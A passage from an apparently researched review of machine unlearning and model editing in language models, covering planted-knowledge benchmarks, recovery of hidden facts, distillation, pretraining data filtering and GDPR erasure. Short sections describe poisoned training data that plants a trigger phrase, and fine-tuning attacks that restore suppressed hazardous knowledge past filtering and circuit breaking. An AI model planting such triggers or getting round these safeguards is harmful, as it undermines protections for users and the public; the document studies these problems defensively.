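In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) planted knowledge on a larger scale to measure how precisely unlearning methods find it. They divided 1,200 synthetic people into six groups and assigned each group its own random 5% of the model's weights, excluding the embeddings, the normalisation layers and the last two transformer layers. They then continued pretraining two OLMo models, with one billion and seven billion parameters, on a mixture of ordinary text and personal data. Ordinary text updated every weight, while text about a person updated only the weights assigned to that person's group.

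Three groups were for forgetting and three for keeping. The tests covered email addresses, phone numbers, birth cities and driver's licence numbers, with 100 people to forget and 100 to keep for each type of data.

The precision score is the probability that unlearning changed a random weight that holds the forgotten data more than it changed a random weight that doesn't, so 0.5 is chance. Boglioni and colleagues tried several definitions of change, such as its size or how far it reversed the original training, and reported each method's highest score.

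They tested AlphaEdit, MemFlex, SimNPO and OracleGrad. They gave OracleGrad the location of the data to forget, and it uses gradient difference to change only the weights that hold those data. The table shows results for email addresses on the smaller model. The middle columns give the share of tokens that matched the true answer.

| Method | Precision | Forgotten data | Retained data | Change in MMLU (points) |
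|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 63.2% | 58.8% | +0.1 |
| MemFlex | 0.500 | 36.8% | 98.0% | −1.5 |
| SimNPO | 0.515 | 17.7% | 100% | −1.8 |
| OracleGrad | 0.915 | 1.6% | 100% | −1.2 |

OracleGrad's precision is high by design because it could not change any other weights. SimNPO unlearned most of the addresses, although its changes were spread almost evenly over the model. On the larger model, its precision was 0.512 and the MMLU score fell by 28.8 points, compared with 1.5 for OracleGrad. Precision hardly varied between types of data. For phone numbers, SimNPO was more thorough than OracleGrad, leaving fewer matching tokens on both models (1.7% against 6.3% on the smaller and 1.1% against 11.0% on the larger).

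To see whether the forgotten data would resurface, Boglioni and colleagues fine-tuned each unlearned model on a small separate set of personal data. They prompted it 200 times about each of the 100 people and counted how many had their data leaked at least once. For email addresses, models unlearned with AlphaEdit and MemFlex leaked a large share of the data, those with SimNPO leaked less, and those with OracleGrad leaked least. Boglioni and colleagues take this as a sign that precise unlearning erases data, while imprecise unlearning only hides it.

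The pattern did not hold for phone and licence numbers, where SimNPO resisted the attack as well as OracleGrad did. MemFlex, which was otherwise easy to attack, leaked no phone numbers on the larger model. That model leaked less in general, but the attack may have been too weak for it. SimNPO and OracleGrad also tended to leak data about the same people, even though they had changed very different weights. Some data may therefore be hard to remove whichever weights are changed, but these comparisons are based on few leaks.

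SimNPO and OracleGrad also differ in both their loss and the weights they update. Boglioni and colleagues did not run gradient difference on the whole model or on an equally large random set of weights, so OracleGrad's resistance could come from its loss, from updating fewer weights or from updating the right ones.

Qian and colleagues compared ways of choosing parameters on LACUNA's larger model and found that the ranking varied with the type of data and the random seed. With gradient difference, their own method did about as well as the best alternative on three types of data, but all eight outside methods beat it on birth cities.

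### Planted and natural storage

Planted knowledge is useful for testing localisation methods because there is no independent record of where an ordinary model stores a fact. Comparing one method with another only shows whether they agree. But an ordinary model may not store anything in a form that resembles LACUNA's planted knowledge.

LACUNA scatters each group's weights at random across the model, so they make up about the same share of every large matrix, which is about 15% for the data to be forgotten. Finding the right layer or matrix therefore can't raise a method's precision. AlphaEdit and MemFlex both choose whole components, so a score of 0.5 on LACUNA does not show that they would fail to find knowledge that an ordinary model kept in a few layers. Boglioni and colleagues also checked precision inside the chosen components and found it no better, but that test also depends on finding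 individual scattered weights.

Ordinary models may also store knowledge in a much more spread-out way. The LACUNA models memorised less personal data than models that could use all their weights, and with only 1% or 2% of the weights per group they memorised too little to be useful. Boglioni and colleagues accept that ordinary models may not always store memories in a narrow location. Lee and colleagues have the same doubt about their own experiment, although they chose 10% of the value vectors because that was enough to learn the forget set about as well as unrestricted training did.

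In *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025) studied naturally stored knowledge in two open models. They searched for single vectors that encode a concept by checking which words each vector makes more likely. Existing unlearning methods barely changed these vectors, but disabling the vectors directly removed the associated knowledge and made adversarial prompts less effective. This suggests that at least some concepts in ordinary models depend heavily on a few identifiable vectors. Because the search selects for such concepts, it does not show how much of a model's knowledge is stored this way.

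### Choosing the location during training

Developers can avoid the difficulty of finding knowledge afterwards by deciding in advance where it should go. Gradient routing, introduced in 2024, masks gradients so that training on chosen data changes only a chosen part of the model's parameters. Selective gradient masking, from 2025, works on the same principle, and LACUNA used it to plant its data. To remove the knowledge, developers delete the chosen parameters.

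The main drawback is that isolated data can't contribute to what the model learns in general. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, also object that each source needs its own set of parameters, which is impractical for millions of documents. Their alternative, NULLs, lets sources share parameters. In the version they trained on Wikipedia, each feed-forward layer has 500 neurons that are always active and a pool of 8,000 "sink" neurons. Each article activates 100 of the sink neurons, chosen by a random number generator seeded with the article's title. On average, any two articles share only one or two sink neurons.

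Training determines which facts end up in the sink neurons, without any explicit rule. When only one article states a fact, training on millions of other articles keeps disturbing what the shared neurons learn from it. The article's sink neurons are active for only about one article in 80, so they suffer less interference and learn the fact first. Once the model predicts the fact well, the gradient shrinks and the shared neurons learn little of it. Facts that appear in many articles accumulate in the shared neurons instead.

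To unlearn an article, the developer stops using that article's sink neurons and uses those of the most similar article instead. Ghosal and colleagues tested this on a one-billion-parameter model trained on about six million articles. Facts found only in the unlearned article mostly disappeared, while facts that other articles also stated survived. Some facts specific to the unlearned article also remained, but a model retrained without that article could infer these too. Gradient ascent and NPO damaged facts in related articles about as quickly as facts in the target article.

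In another test, where the Harry Potter books were one source, disabling the sink raised the model's loss on the books to that of a model that had never seen them. When Ghosal and colleagues fine-tuned the model on some of the text, it relearned the rest at about the same rate as the model that had never seen the books. In an ordinary transformer, the effects of NPO disappeared within ten steps. NULLs also lost little general ability, averaging 56.0% accuracy on four benchmarks, compared with 55.5% for an ordinary transformer of the same size.

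Disabling a sink does not permanently delete the article, because the sink's weights stay in the model and anyone who has them and the article's title could switch the sink back on. Setting those weights to zero would prevent this, but each deletion would remove 100 of the 8,000 neurons in every layer. After 100 unrelated deletions, about 72% of those neurons would be gone, along with a similar share of every other article's sink.

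Developers must also define the sources before training, as with SISA. If each of Petra Vanholt's twelve documents were a separate source, her birthplace could end up in the shared neurons because several sources repeat it. Disabling all twelve sinks might then leave "Trieste" in place, although retraining without the documents would remove it. Treating everything from the same owner as one source would avoid this. Ghosal and colleagues have not tested models above one billion parameters, requests that cut across sources, or whether the separation survives later fine-tuning.

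### Whether location matters or methods fail to find it

The experiments of Hase and colleagues support only the claim that causal tracing does not identify the best layer to edit. A better method might. In the experiments of Lee and Qian and their colleagues, the knowledge was planted in a known location, so the results support a broader claim that location matters little for the balance between forgetting and retention, as measured straight after unlearning.

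LACUNA's precision scores support the other claim, that present methods do not find the weights that hold the data, at least when those weights are scattered at random. Its recovery test and the relearning test of Guo and colleagues suggest that location may affect how long forgetting lasts. That would fit the earlier two-layer example, where an edit to layer 6 hides a fact that layer 18 still stores. Later training could weaken the edit and bring the fact back. NULLs shows that choosing the location during training can make removal last, but in that case the developer can switch the neurons off without working out new values for them.

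None of these studies combined a known location, a random control and a recovery test. A researcher could do so with LACUNA's models by running gradient difference once on the weights that hold the data to be forgotten and once on an equal number of randomly chosen weights. Both runs would stop at the same level of forgetting, and the researcher would then compare how much of that data each model leaks after further training. If both leaked equally, location would not explain OracleGrad's resistance to recovery.

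## After an edit or an unlearning run, is the knowledge gone or hidden?

An edited or unlearned model that no longer answers "Trieste" may have lost the fact or may still hold it in a form that its answers don't show. If the knowledge is gone, the model has to learn it as if it had never seen the documents. Hidden knowledge comes back with little effort or still shows in the model's internal states. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, also describes a case in between, where knowledge has become weaker inside a model without disappearing.

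Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give an exact definition. Let $Y$ be the answer to a question, $\theta$ the trained parameters and $U$ the unlearning procedure. The procedure has removed the answer if

$$
I(U(\theta);Y)=0,
$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. If Petra Vanholt's twelve documents had named Graz instead of Trieste, training would have produced different parameters. After complete removal, nobody could tell from the parameters which city the documents had named. The definition only suits facts that are practically impossible to guess from other knowledge.

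Nobody can calculate this quantity for a large model, so researchers try to recover the answer by asking the question in other ways, examining the model's hidden states or parameters, or training the model a little further to see whether the knowledge returns. Recovering the answer is stronger evidence than failing to recover it. Suppose $Y$ has two equally likely values, and a test recovers the right one from the unlearned model 90% of the time. The parameters must still hold at least 0.53 of the original 1 bit of information. If the test is right only half the time, the knowledge may be gone, or the test may have been too weak to find it.

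### Clean answers from informative hidden states

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Do LLMs Really Forget?* that a model's hidden states can still contain a fact when its outputs reveal nothing about it. For example, suppose the last hidden state has two numbers, and the second is 1 if Vanholt was born in Trieste and −1 if she was born in Graz. If the output matrix adds the same multiple of this second number to every token's score, the probabilities don't depend on it, because only differences between scores affect them. Anyone who can read the hidden state can still tell the city from the second number.

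The proof shows only that this can happen. To see whether it does, Reisizadeh and colleagues trained small decoders to produce answers from the hidden states of unlearned models, then tested them on other questions from the forget set. For one question about MUSE's news articles, the correct answer was 2005, the year of a party. A model unlearned with NPO output 2004, but a decoder three layers before the end output 2005. The decoders also found a lot of knowledge after RMU, where simpler probes had found little.

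A decoder can also learn to guess typical answers, so it helps to compare the unlearned model with a retrained one. Lee, Kim and Jo (2026) propose a score based on this comparison in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*. They insert hidden states from the unlearned model into the original model, which can still read the fact from them if it is there, and measure how far the answer's log-probability falls. They then repeat this with the retrained model's hidden states. If the retrained model's states lower the log-probability by 2.0 at some layer and the unlearned model's lower it by 0.5, that layer scores 0.25. The full score runs from 0 (intact) to 1 (erased as far as in the retrained model). Models that had seen half of the forgotten TOFU authors scored between 0.46 and 0.50, close to the expected 0.5. The method needs a retrained model, so it is more useful for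 comparing unlearning methods than for checking a real deletion.

### Facts deleted by editing

Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023) ran an early test of deletion by editing in *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*. They took 587 CounterFact facts that GPT-J could recall, deleted them one at a time with ROME or MEMIT, and tried to recover the old answers. They counted an attempt as successful if the answer was among 20 candidates. They argue that a phone number on a short list of candidates is hardly private, even if the right number isn't marked.

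The table shows how often they succeeded with access to the model's hidden states and with access only to its outputs. The first column lists the goal of each edit.

| Aim of the edit | ROME: hidden states | ROME: outputs only | MEMIT: hidden states | MEMIT: outputs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer "dummy" | 37.7% | 29.0% | 72.6% | 49.3% |
| Give a false answer | 99.8% | 20.1% | 98.8% | 36.4% |
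| Make the old answer unlikely | 25.4% | 22.8% | 46.2% | 34.1% |
| Make every layer uncertain | 2.4% | 27.9% | 39.0% | 50.8% |

These edits had worked by the usual measure, with most scoring above 95%. The second row is for ordinary editing. The old answer almost always remained readable inside the model, although the rate for ROME on zsRE was 45%.

The last row shows a defence that Patil and colleagues designed against tests of hidden states. It worked well with ROME but did nothing against rephrased questions. Adding paraphrases to the edit didn't help either, unless the edit was so strong that it badly damaged neighbouring facts. Some of the attacks' successes may be luck, since 20 candidates will sometimes include a common answer such as a large country. Luck is less likely to explain the 18% success rate they reached with ROME and a single candidate.

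### Recovery through unrelated facts

Further training can bring back hidden knowledge, but it can also teach the model the answers again. Deeb and Roger separated these effects by using facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as the years of unconnected events. They unlearned all the facts in a set, retrained the model on four fifths of them and tested it on the rest. Any recovery on the remaining fifth had to come from knowledge still in the parameters. One set consisted of invented birthdays. As a check, they gave the same training to a model that had never seen these birthdays, and it scored at most 31% on the held-out ones.

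They tested gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers, mainly on Llama 3 8B. Their recovery rate divides the unlearned model's accuracy after retraining by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. For facts learned in pretraining, it was at least 88% with every method. Stronger unlearning made little difference. Even when RMU was strong enough to cut accuracy on material the model was meant to retain to 25%, retraining recovered much of the knowledge of event years.

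For the birthdays, which the model had learned in fine-tuning, recovery was still high after RMU but below 35% after gradient difference and training on wrong answers. A rate of 35% may mean almost complete removal, because if the original model scores 80% on questions with four options, a model that only guesses already has a recovery rate of 31%. Benchmarks such as TOFU, which also teach their facts by fine-tuning, may therefore make unlearning look more thorough than it would be for pretrained knowledge.

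Deeb and Roger also checked that their test could detect knowledge they had hidden on purpose. They taught a model birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then unlearned some of them by changing only the second half. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell from 98% to 35%, and retraining on other birthdays raised it to 83%. The test could still miss knowledge if a method hid each fact in a different way.

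Multiple-choice scores can also overstate recovery. *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, a small study posted on LessWrong, found that only 40% to 47% of a sample of recovered answers came with reasoning that supported them. The share was 60% to 63% for answers that had been right all along, so the unlearned models' reasoning was often poor even when the answer had not needed recovering.

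### Traces in the parameters

The 285 concept vectors that Hong and colleagues found across Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B, described in the previous section, make it possible to examine the parameters directly. Each vector corresponds to a concept, such as Harry Potter. After unlearning with gradient ascent, gradient difference or NPO, the vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.999 with their old versions, where 1 means the same direction, even though the models' answers about the concepts had changed a great deal.

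Both can be true because unlearning can lower a value vector's activation without changing the vector. In a test on ten concepts, gradient difference lowered the average activation from 2.50 to 2.14, and adversarial prompts then raised it to as much as 3.51.

MEMIT changed the vectors more, with similarities between 0.90 and 0.96, partly because it edits the matrix that contains them. It also removed more knowledge of the concepts than the fine-tuning methods did and preserved more of the model's other knowledge. But a single vector rarely holds everything about a concept. When Hong and colleagues damaged only the concept's own vector in Llama-2, answers about the concept still had an overlap of 0.53 with the old ones, compared with 0.95 for answers about unrelated concepts. Some knowledge of a concept can therefore remain after its vector has changed, although an unchanged vector is still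 good evidence that knowledge remains.

Later work, including LACUNA's recovery tests, supports the same conclusion. In *The Tokens Remember*, Baser, Nawal and colleagues (2026) recovered many original answers after both edits and unlearning. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that unlearning facts about fictional authors suppressed the usual phrasing of an answer more than its key word.

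### Facts that the model can still infer

A deleted fact can also be inferred from related facts that remain in the model. If a model no longer outputs that Mount Fuji is a volcano but still outputs that it has a crater formed by volcanic activity, anyone can infer the first fact from the second. Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, measured this effect using 200 facts for each of two models, with seven and eight billion parameters. After unlearning, they collected the related facts that the model still output as true, in chains of up to three steps. Another language model then rated from 0 to 5 how confidently it could infer the deleted fact from these alone.

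They measured the effectiveness of unlearning with and without the related facts. Including these facts lowered the measured effectiveness by at least 20% in most of the 40 settings, and by over 30% in more than half. Some of the largest percentage drops come from methods that had hardly worked, such as one whose score fell from 0.037 to −0.003, where 1 is complete success. In a more successful run, NPO's score fell from 0.69 to 0.59, and 94% of the model's answers about neighbouring facts stayed the same. The score for one version of gradient difference fell only from 0.96 to 0.90, but that method had changed more than four fifths of the neighbouring answers.

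Whether this counts as a failure depends on the request. Strict unlearning permits the inference, because a model retrained without the forget set would also keep the related facts. Someone who wants a secret suppressed would count it as a failure. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) therefore looks for a minimum cut, the lowest-weight set of supporting facts whose removal breaks every chain to the target, and unlearns those too. This gave deeper forgetting, but it deletes true facts that nobody asked to remove. In the Vanholt example, the model might have to forget where she went to school.

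### Distilling into fresh weights

If hidden knowledge stays in the old weights, one option is to discard them. Distillation trains a student model to reproduce the output probabilities of a teacher. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) began by using it to show how little a model's outputs reveal about hidden knowledge. They trained a small model on English and Korean text, and another model on the English text alone. They then trained two students to match the English-only model's outputs on both languages, one starting from the bilingual model's weights and the other from random weights.

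Both students matched the clean model almost perfectly. When all three models were then trained further on Korean, the student that started from the old weights learned it much faster than the clean model. The student that started from random weights learned at about the clean model's pace. An experiment with arithmetic showed the same pattern. The student that started from the old weights had achieved nearly perfect unlearning by a definition that compares only outputs, like that of Ren and colleagues. But its weights still held something that made Korean easy to recover, because training it to match outputs did not require removing that.

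A developer has no clean model to copy, so Lee and colleagues trained students with fresh weights to copy an unlearned model instead. These students again relearned the unwanted ability much more slowly than their teachers did, sometimes almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. The result depends on the teacher, because a student also copies any unwanted ability that still shows in the teacher's outputs.

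Training a student from scratch takes a lot of compute, so they also tried starting from damaged weights,

$$
\theta_{\text{start}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}}+\alpha\beta N,
$$

where $N$ is random noise and $\beta$ its scale. A larger $\alpha$ destroys more of the old weights, which makes relearning slower but takes more training to repair. At its strongest, the method matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, with 60% to 80% of the compute. That is a small saving compared with ordinary unlearning, which takes a tiny fraction of retraining. The larger saving is in labelling, because only 0.01% of the training data needed labels. For a developer who already plans to distil a model into a smaller one, unlearning it first adds little work.

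The results were weaker on a realistic model. With Gemma-2-2B and WMDP, distillation slowed relearning but lowered MMLU scores by 4.88% on average, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect they trained the student too little, since they used only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining. They tested the removal of broad abilities and fields of knowledge, so it is unclear how well distillation would remove a single fact, such as a person's birthplace.

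### Hosted models and public weights

A company that serves a model behind an interface can filter questions and replies, limit repeated attempts and withdraw the model. Users can't read the model's hidden states, and they can train it further only if the company offers that service. Hiding may then be enough for Vanholt, if she only wants the model to stop telling people where she was born. Deeb and Roger accept that making information hard to reach may suffice for safety, but they warn that researchers tend to overestimate how hard it is to reach. Patil and colleagues, for example, recovered some deleted facts from outputs alone. Users may even be able to tell that a developer tried to remove something, since *Unlearning Isn't Invisible* shows that a simple classifier can detect unlearning from a model's text.

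The owner of the twelve documents asked for strict unlearning, so hiding their contents does not meet that request, no matter how the company serves the model.

Hiding offers much less protection once the weights are public. Anyone can inspect or retrain a copy, and the developer can't recall it. Some of the methods that *K-Bench* (2026) describes leave the weights unchanged and act only while the model runs, for example by altering the input, so a user with the weights can skip that step. Removal also has a limit, because someone who has the twelve documents can train any public model on them.

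## Where do the three goals conflict?

In the Vanholt case, correcting the answer, tracing it to its sources and removing the twelve documents can conflict. The developer can avoid some conflicts by doing these tasks in the right order, but others follow from the goals themselves.

### "Graz", "Vienna" or "I don't know"

Editing the model to answer "Graz" does not achieve strict unlearning, because nothing in particular would lead a model retrained without the twelve documents to give that answer. If the retrained model answers "Vienna", matching it would not achieve the edit, which requires "Graz".

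The developer can still meet both requests by unlearning first and editing afterwards. If the unlearned model is indistinguishable from the retrained one, applying the same edit to both keeps them indistinguishable, provided the editing procedure doesn't use the twelve documents. Editing first is riskier because ROME's update depends on the difference between the layer's new and old outputs, and the old output reflects what the model learned from the documents.

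A refusal avoids stating anything false, but it can reveal that someone asked for a removal. If the model guesses the birthplaces of other obscure novelists and declines only for Vanholt, a user can work out why. But a retrained model lacks the evidence in the deleted documents, so its guesses may be plausible but false. Yoon and colleagues discuss this objection to their position and reply that unlearning guarantees only that the data's influence is removed, not that answers are true. For a real person, though, a false birthplace could lead to a second request, for a correction.

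### A fact that other documents still state

Strict unlearning of the twelve documents can succeed even if the model still answers "Trieste", because it may have learned the fact from other text. Yoon and colleagues accept this result. The owner of the documents then has no grounds for complaint, but Vanholt does if she wanted her birthplace kept private. Suppressing "Trieste" would satisfy her but not the owner, and it would also remove a fact that the model could have learned from permitted sources.

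### Attribution after an edit or a deletion

An edited answer has no source document, but an influence function still returns a score for every document. Suppose a developer edits the parameter of the earlier model, which was trained on 1, 2, 3 and 10, from 4 to 7. The gradient for 10 is now $7-10=-3$, so the formula predicts that removing 10 would lower the parameter by 0.75. But the edit sets the parameter to 7 whatever the training data were, so removing 10 would change nothing. The prediction fails because the formula assumes that the parameter minimises the training loss, which is no longer true after the edit. Similarly, an influence function might rank articles about Graz highly for the edited answer "Graz", although none of them produced it. To explain the answer, a developer would need a record of past edits.

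Deletion can also make old influence scores wrong. With all four numbers in the data, removing 3 raises the mean from 4 to about 4.33. After 10 is deleted, removing 3 lowers the mean from 2 to 1.5, so the influence of 3 has changed sign. Similarly, if the developer deletes eleven of the twelve Vanholt documents, the remaining one could go from having almost no influence to accounting for most of the answer. The researcher would have to recalculate the scores after every change to the model or its data.

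### Keeping data in order to delete it

Influence functions and most unlearning methods need the training text itself, as do membership inference tests of the result. The model-state arithmetic of Rezaei and colleagues also needs an earlier checkpoint, and they encourage developers to keep indexes of when a model encounters each piece of information. A developer who destroys the twelve documents on the day of the request can no longer use these methods to make the model unlearn them or to check that it has.

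European data protection law also provides for both erasing and keeping data. *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), known as the GDPR, gives people a right to have their personal data erased. Article 17 makes an exception where keeping the data is necessary for legal claims or to comply with a legal obligation. Article 18 provides an intermediate option where the developer stores the data but mostly may not use it, for example while checking a disputed fact.

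The European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2024), which brings together Europe's data protection regulators, issued an opinion on AI models that covers both documenting training data and erasing it. Regulators should ideally check that a developer's documentation covers the privacy measures for each source of training data, including web addresses. But if a developer has used data unlawfully, regulators may order it to erase part of the dataset, all of it, or even the model.

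A developer could sensibly unlearn the documents, test the result, then delete the text and keep only a record of its source. The record would show what the developer did, but nobody could calculate an influence score from it.

### The case for a narrow meaning of "unlearning"

Yoon and colleagues would reserve the word "unlearning" for removing a precisely specified set of data, judged against a retrained model. They would use other names, such as suppression, editing or refusal, for methods that only change a model's outputs. Their main concern is that researchers often promise data removal in a paper's introduction but then measure only whether the model stops giving the old answers.

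They also respond to the objection that removing knowledge about a person or a dangerous subject is useful and fits the ordinary meaning of "forget". They agree that it is useful but raise the same boundary problem as Tan and Gong, since a request to forget Stephen King doesn't settle whether the model should also forget his books.

If the only risk is that users see a piece of information, a model that never reveals it has arguably forgotten it for all practical purposes. That is not enough if the data's influence has to be removed or if the forgetting has to survive further training.

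The most practical objection is that nobody can retrain a frontier model for every request. Yoon and colleagues answer that a goal can be clear even if it is hard to reach. Researchers can use a substitute for the retrained model and say what it approximates. The substitute could be the last checkpoint before the model saw the data, a smaller retrained model, or a model with only the fine-tuning stage repeated.

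They are more flexible about the word "unlearning" and accept "data unlearning" and "behaviour unlearning" as a reasonable compromise, as long as each label determines what counts as evidence. This suggests that the choice of word matters less than naming the model used for comparison.

### Abilities derived from the deleted data

The retraining standard also covers what a model learned to do from the deleted data, which Yoon and colleagues call derived capabilities. Suppose a developer trains a model, without permission, on step-by-step mathematical solutions written by another company's model, and the developer's model gets better at mathematics in general. If the other company demands that the developer unlearn the solutions, a model that refuses those problems keeps most of the improvement. To detect this, the developer would need to compare the model's performance on new problems with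 that of a model that never saw the solutions.

If the original model solves 70% of new problems and the retrained model 55% (both numbers are invented), strict unlearning requires a score near 55%. An editor's locality test would count that drop as 15 points of damage, and so would most unlearning benchmarks, which treat general ability as something to preserve. Yoon and colleagues recommend measuring usefulness relative to the retrained model. This follows from their definition, but it requires a comparison that developers of large models usually can't make. Without it, they would have to estimate how much of the ability came from the disputed data, and current attribution methods are not reliable enough for that.

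Poisoned data are a clearer case because nobody wants to keep the derived behaviour. An attacker might add examples that make a model misbehave whenever a prompt contains a certain phrase. Making the model forget the wording of those examples does not help if the phrase still triggers the misbehaviour. Yoon and colleagues cite experiments in which existing unlearning methods often failed to remove such effects, even though the forget set contained only poisoned examples.

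### When the order of training matters

A developer who accepts the retraining standard may still be unable to meet it using only the forget set. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) studies "local" methods, which use only gradients calculated on the forget set. Developers usually train language models in stages, and training on the same stages in a different order produces different parameters. Local unlearning can increase that difference.

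Suppose two one-parameter models were trained on the same data in different orders and ended with parameters of 2.0 and 2.1. Gradient ascent on the number 10, with a step size of 0.1, changes each parameter to $\theta+0.1(\theta-10)$. Each step multiplies the gap between them by 1.1. After 50 steps the gap has grown from 0.1 to about 11.7, so at most one of the models can be close to any given target.

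Yu and colleagues proved a general version for linear regression with more parameters than examples. Let $X_U$ be the matrix of the $k$ forgotten inputs, $\eta$ the step size and $\Delta\theta_0$ the difference between the two models before unlearning. After $t$ steps of gradient ascent the difference is

$$
\Delta\theta_t=\Big(I+\frac{2\eta}{k}X_U^\top X_U\Big)^{t}\Delta\theta_0 .
$$

The difference between the two models grows exponentially in the directions that the forgotten inputs cover and stays the same in all others. After enough steps, the models cannot both be within a fixed distance of the same retrained model. But gradient ascent on this loss diverges anyway, so the theorem has little bearing on a short, well-chosen run.

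The experiments used short runs on five Llama and Qwen models with about 1 to 14 billion parameters. Each model went through four stages of fine-tuning: general instructions, TOFU's invented authors, school mathematics, and refusals of unsafe requests. The refusal stage came first, second, third or last, while the other stages kept their order. Every model then went through the same procedure to unlearn the refusals.

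The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B. Forgetting is the fall in the average log-probability of a refusal. The last column shows how well the model retained the answers about TOFU's authors after NPO, where 1 means that their probability did not change.

| Position of the refusals in training | Forgetting, gradient ascent | Forgetting, NPO | Forgetting, SimNPO | TOFU answers after NPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
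| First | 14.9 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 0.45 |
| Second | 7.2 | 2.2 | 1.7 | 0.45 |
| Third | 8.2 | 3.4 | 1.7 | 0.22 |
| Last | 2.9 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.93 |

Without the refusals, all four versions would have gone through the same three stages in the same order, so one retrained model would be the reference for all of them. Their results differ, so they can't all match it. Yu and colleagues did not train that model, so the experiment doesn't show how far each version was from it.

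In 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method, forgetting was slowest when unlearning came immediately after the model had learned the refusals. Benchmarks in which the model learns the forget set in a final round of fine-tuning may therefore be a poor guide to how quickly a method suppresses older data. The order of training also affected how far forgetting spread. In a separate test, a 3-billion-parameter model learned two wordings of the same unsafe answer and then unlearned one of them. This made the other wording unlikely in only two of six training orders.

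Yu and colleagues conclude that a method cannot match retraining if it uses only forget-set gradients and no knowledge of the training history. This does not rule out strict unlearning, because the result does not cover model-state arithmetic, which uses the training history; datamodel matching, which uses retained data; or SISA, which changes the original training.

The definition of unlearning compares the unlearned model with one retrained using the same procedure, including the same order of training stages. Different orders can lead to different retrained models, so someone who has only the weights and the forget set, without the developer's training records, does not know which retrained model to aim for.

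### Hazardous knowledge and filtering before training

For hazardous knowledge, such as the kind the WMDP benchmark tests, the aim is suppression, and a retrained model is the wrong target to match. Tan and Gong's proposal to base unlearning requests on knowledge instead of data suits this kind of case best. Yoon and colleagues consider suppression worthwhile here and object only to calling it unlearning.

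Further training often brings back knowledge that was suppressed after training. The alternative is to remove the material before training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this with text related to biological threats. They used a keyword list to flag documents with at least two suspicious terms. In the stricter version, they removed all the flagged documents, about 8% of the pretraining documents. In a milder version, a small classifier checked the flagged documents in the last phase of training and restored those it classified as harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the training compute.

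The filtered models, with 6.9 billion parameters, did about as well as an unfiltered one on general benchmarks. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out. That is more than ten times as much training as models with safeguards added afterward could resist. O'Brien and colleagues warn that this much training still takes only a modest amount of compute for a determined attacker, although good training data on real weapons might be hard to obtain.

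Filtering also did not stop models from using an answer contained in a passage in the prompt. Circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its hidden states for harmful text, prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood further training combined with a supplied passage. Filtering also seems to suit precise knowledge better than general tendencies, since other studies found that models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues also added documents with false information about biological threats, an approach closer to editing. This worked no better than filtering alone and often raised the filtered models' scores on the questions.

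In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed single tokens from the training data instead of whole documents, with medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They filtered by token partly because influence functions had shown that some tokens in a document matter much more than others. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, took about 7,000 times as much training compute as an unfiltered model with the same medical performance. With document filtering, it took only about 30 times as much.

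A filtered model never saw the removed text, so it already meets the strict standard for that text. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, deliberately went further by filtering out medical documents and taking one step of gradient ascent on some of them after every 50 ordinary training steps. They then measured how much medical text each model needed in fine-tuning to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. The results are for models with one billion parameters.

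| Method | Medical text needed (tokens) |
|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering with gradient ascent during training | 2.09 million |

The last result is the best for safety, but it fails the retraining standard because medicine is harder to teach to this model than to one that never saw the documents. The protection is also small in absolute terms, since two million tokens are only about 0.01% of the pretraining text. The method also made the model somewhat worse at biology questions than document filtering did.

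If a request arrives after training, filtering the training data can only help with the next model. Vanholt's publisher and the owner of the documents would have to wait for that model or accept a change to the current one.

### Which technique suits which request

Article 16 of the GDPR gives people the right to have inaccurate personal data about them corrected "without undue delay". The right belongs to the person concerned, so the publisher could use it only on Vanholt's behalf. Model editing fits this right most closely because the person supplies the correct answer, but an edit can fail to change related answers. The developer should also correct the twelve documents, or the next model will learn "Trieste" again.

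Article 17 gives people a right to erasure on certain grounds, such as when they withdraw their consent and there is no other legal basis, or when the processing was unlawful. Exceptions include freedom of expression and research in the public interest. The right covers personal data about someone, whichever documents contain it, so it fits neither technical goal exactly. Removing the twelve documents may leave Vanholt's birthplace in the model, and suppressing the birthplace may leave other information about her.

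Neither article mentions trained models or says whether suppression is enough. The EDPB doesn't settle this either, and leaves regulators to judge each case on its facts. It says they may take retraining into account when they choose a remedy for unlawful processing. Its optional safeguards for models in use include output filters and techniques that "attempt to remove or suppress personal data".

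Both duties are easier to meet before training. The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) recommend filtering out personal data before and after collection. For accuracy, they recommend reliable sources, timestamps and checks on the data before training. The law may also change. The privacy campaign group noyb says in its statement *AI* that EU member states have approved a GDPR amendment that creates "massive loopholes" for AI.

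The right technique for a copyright complaint depends on what the owner objects to. Blocking specific passages may be enough if the objection is that the model reproduces them. If the owner objects to the developer training on the text at all, only retraining or something close to it removes what the model gained from the text.

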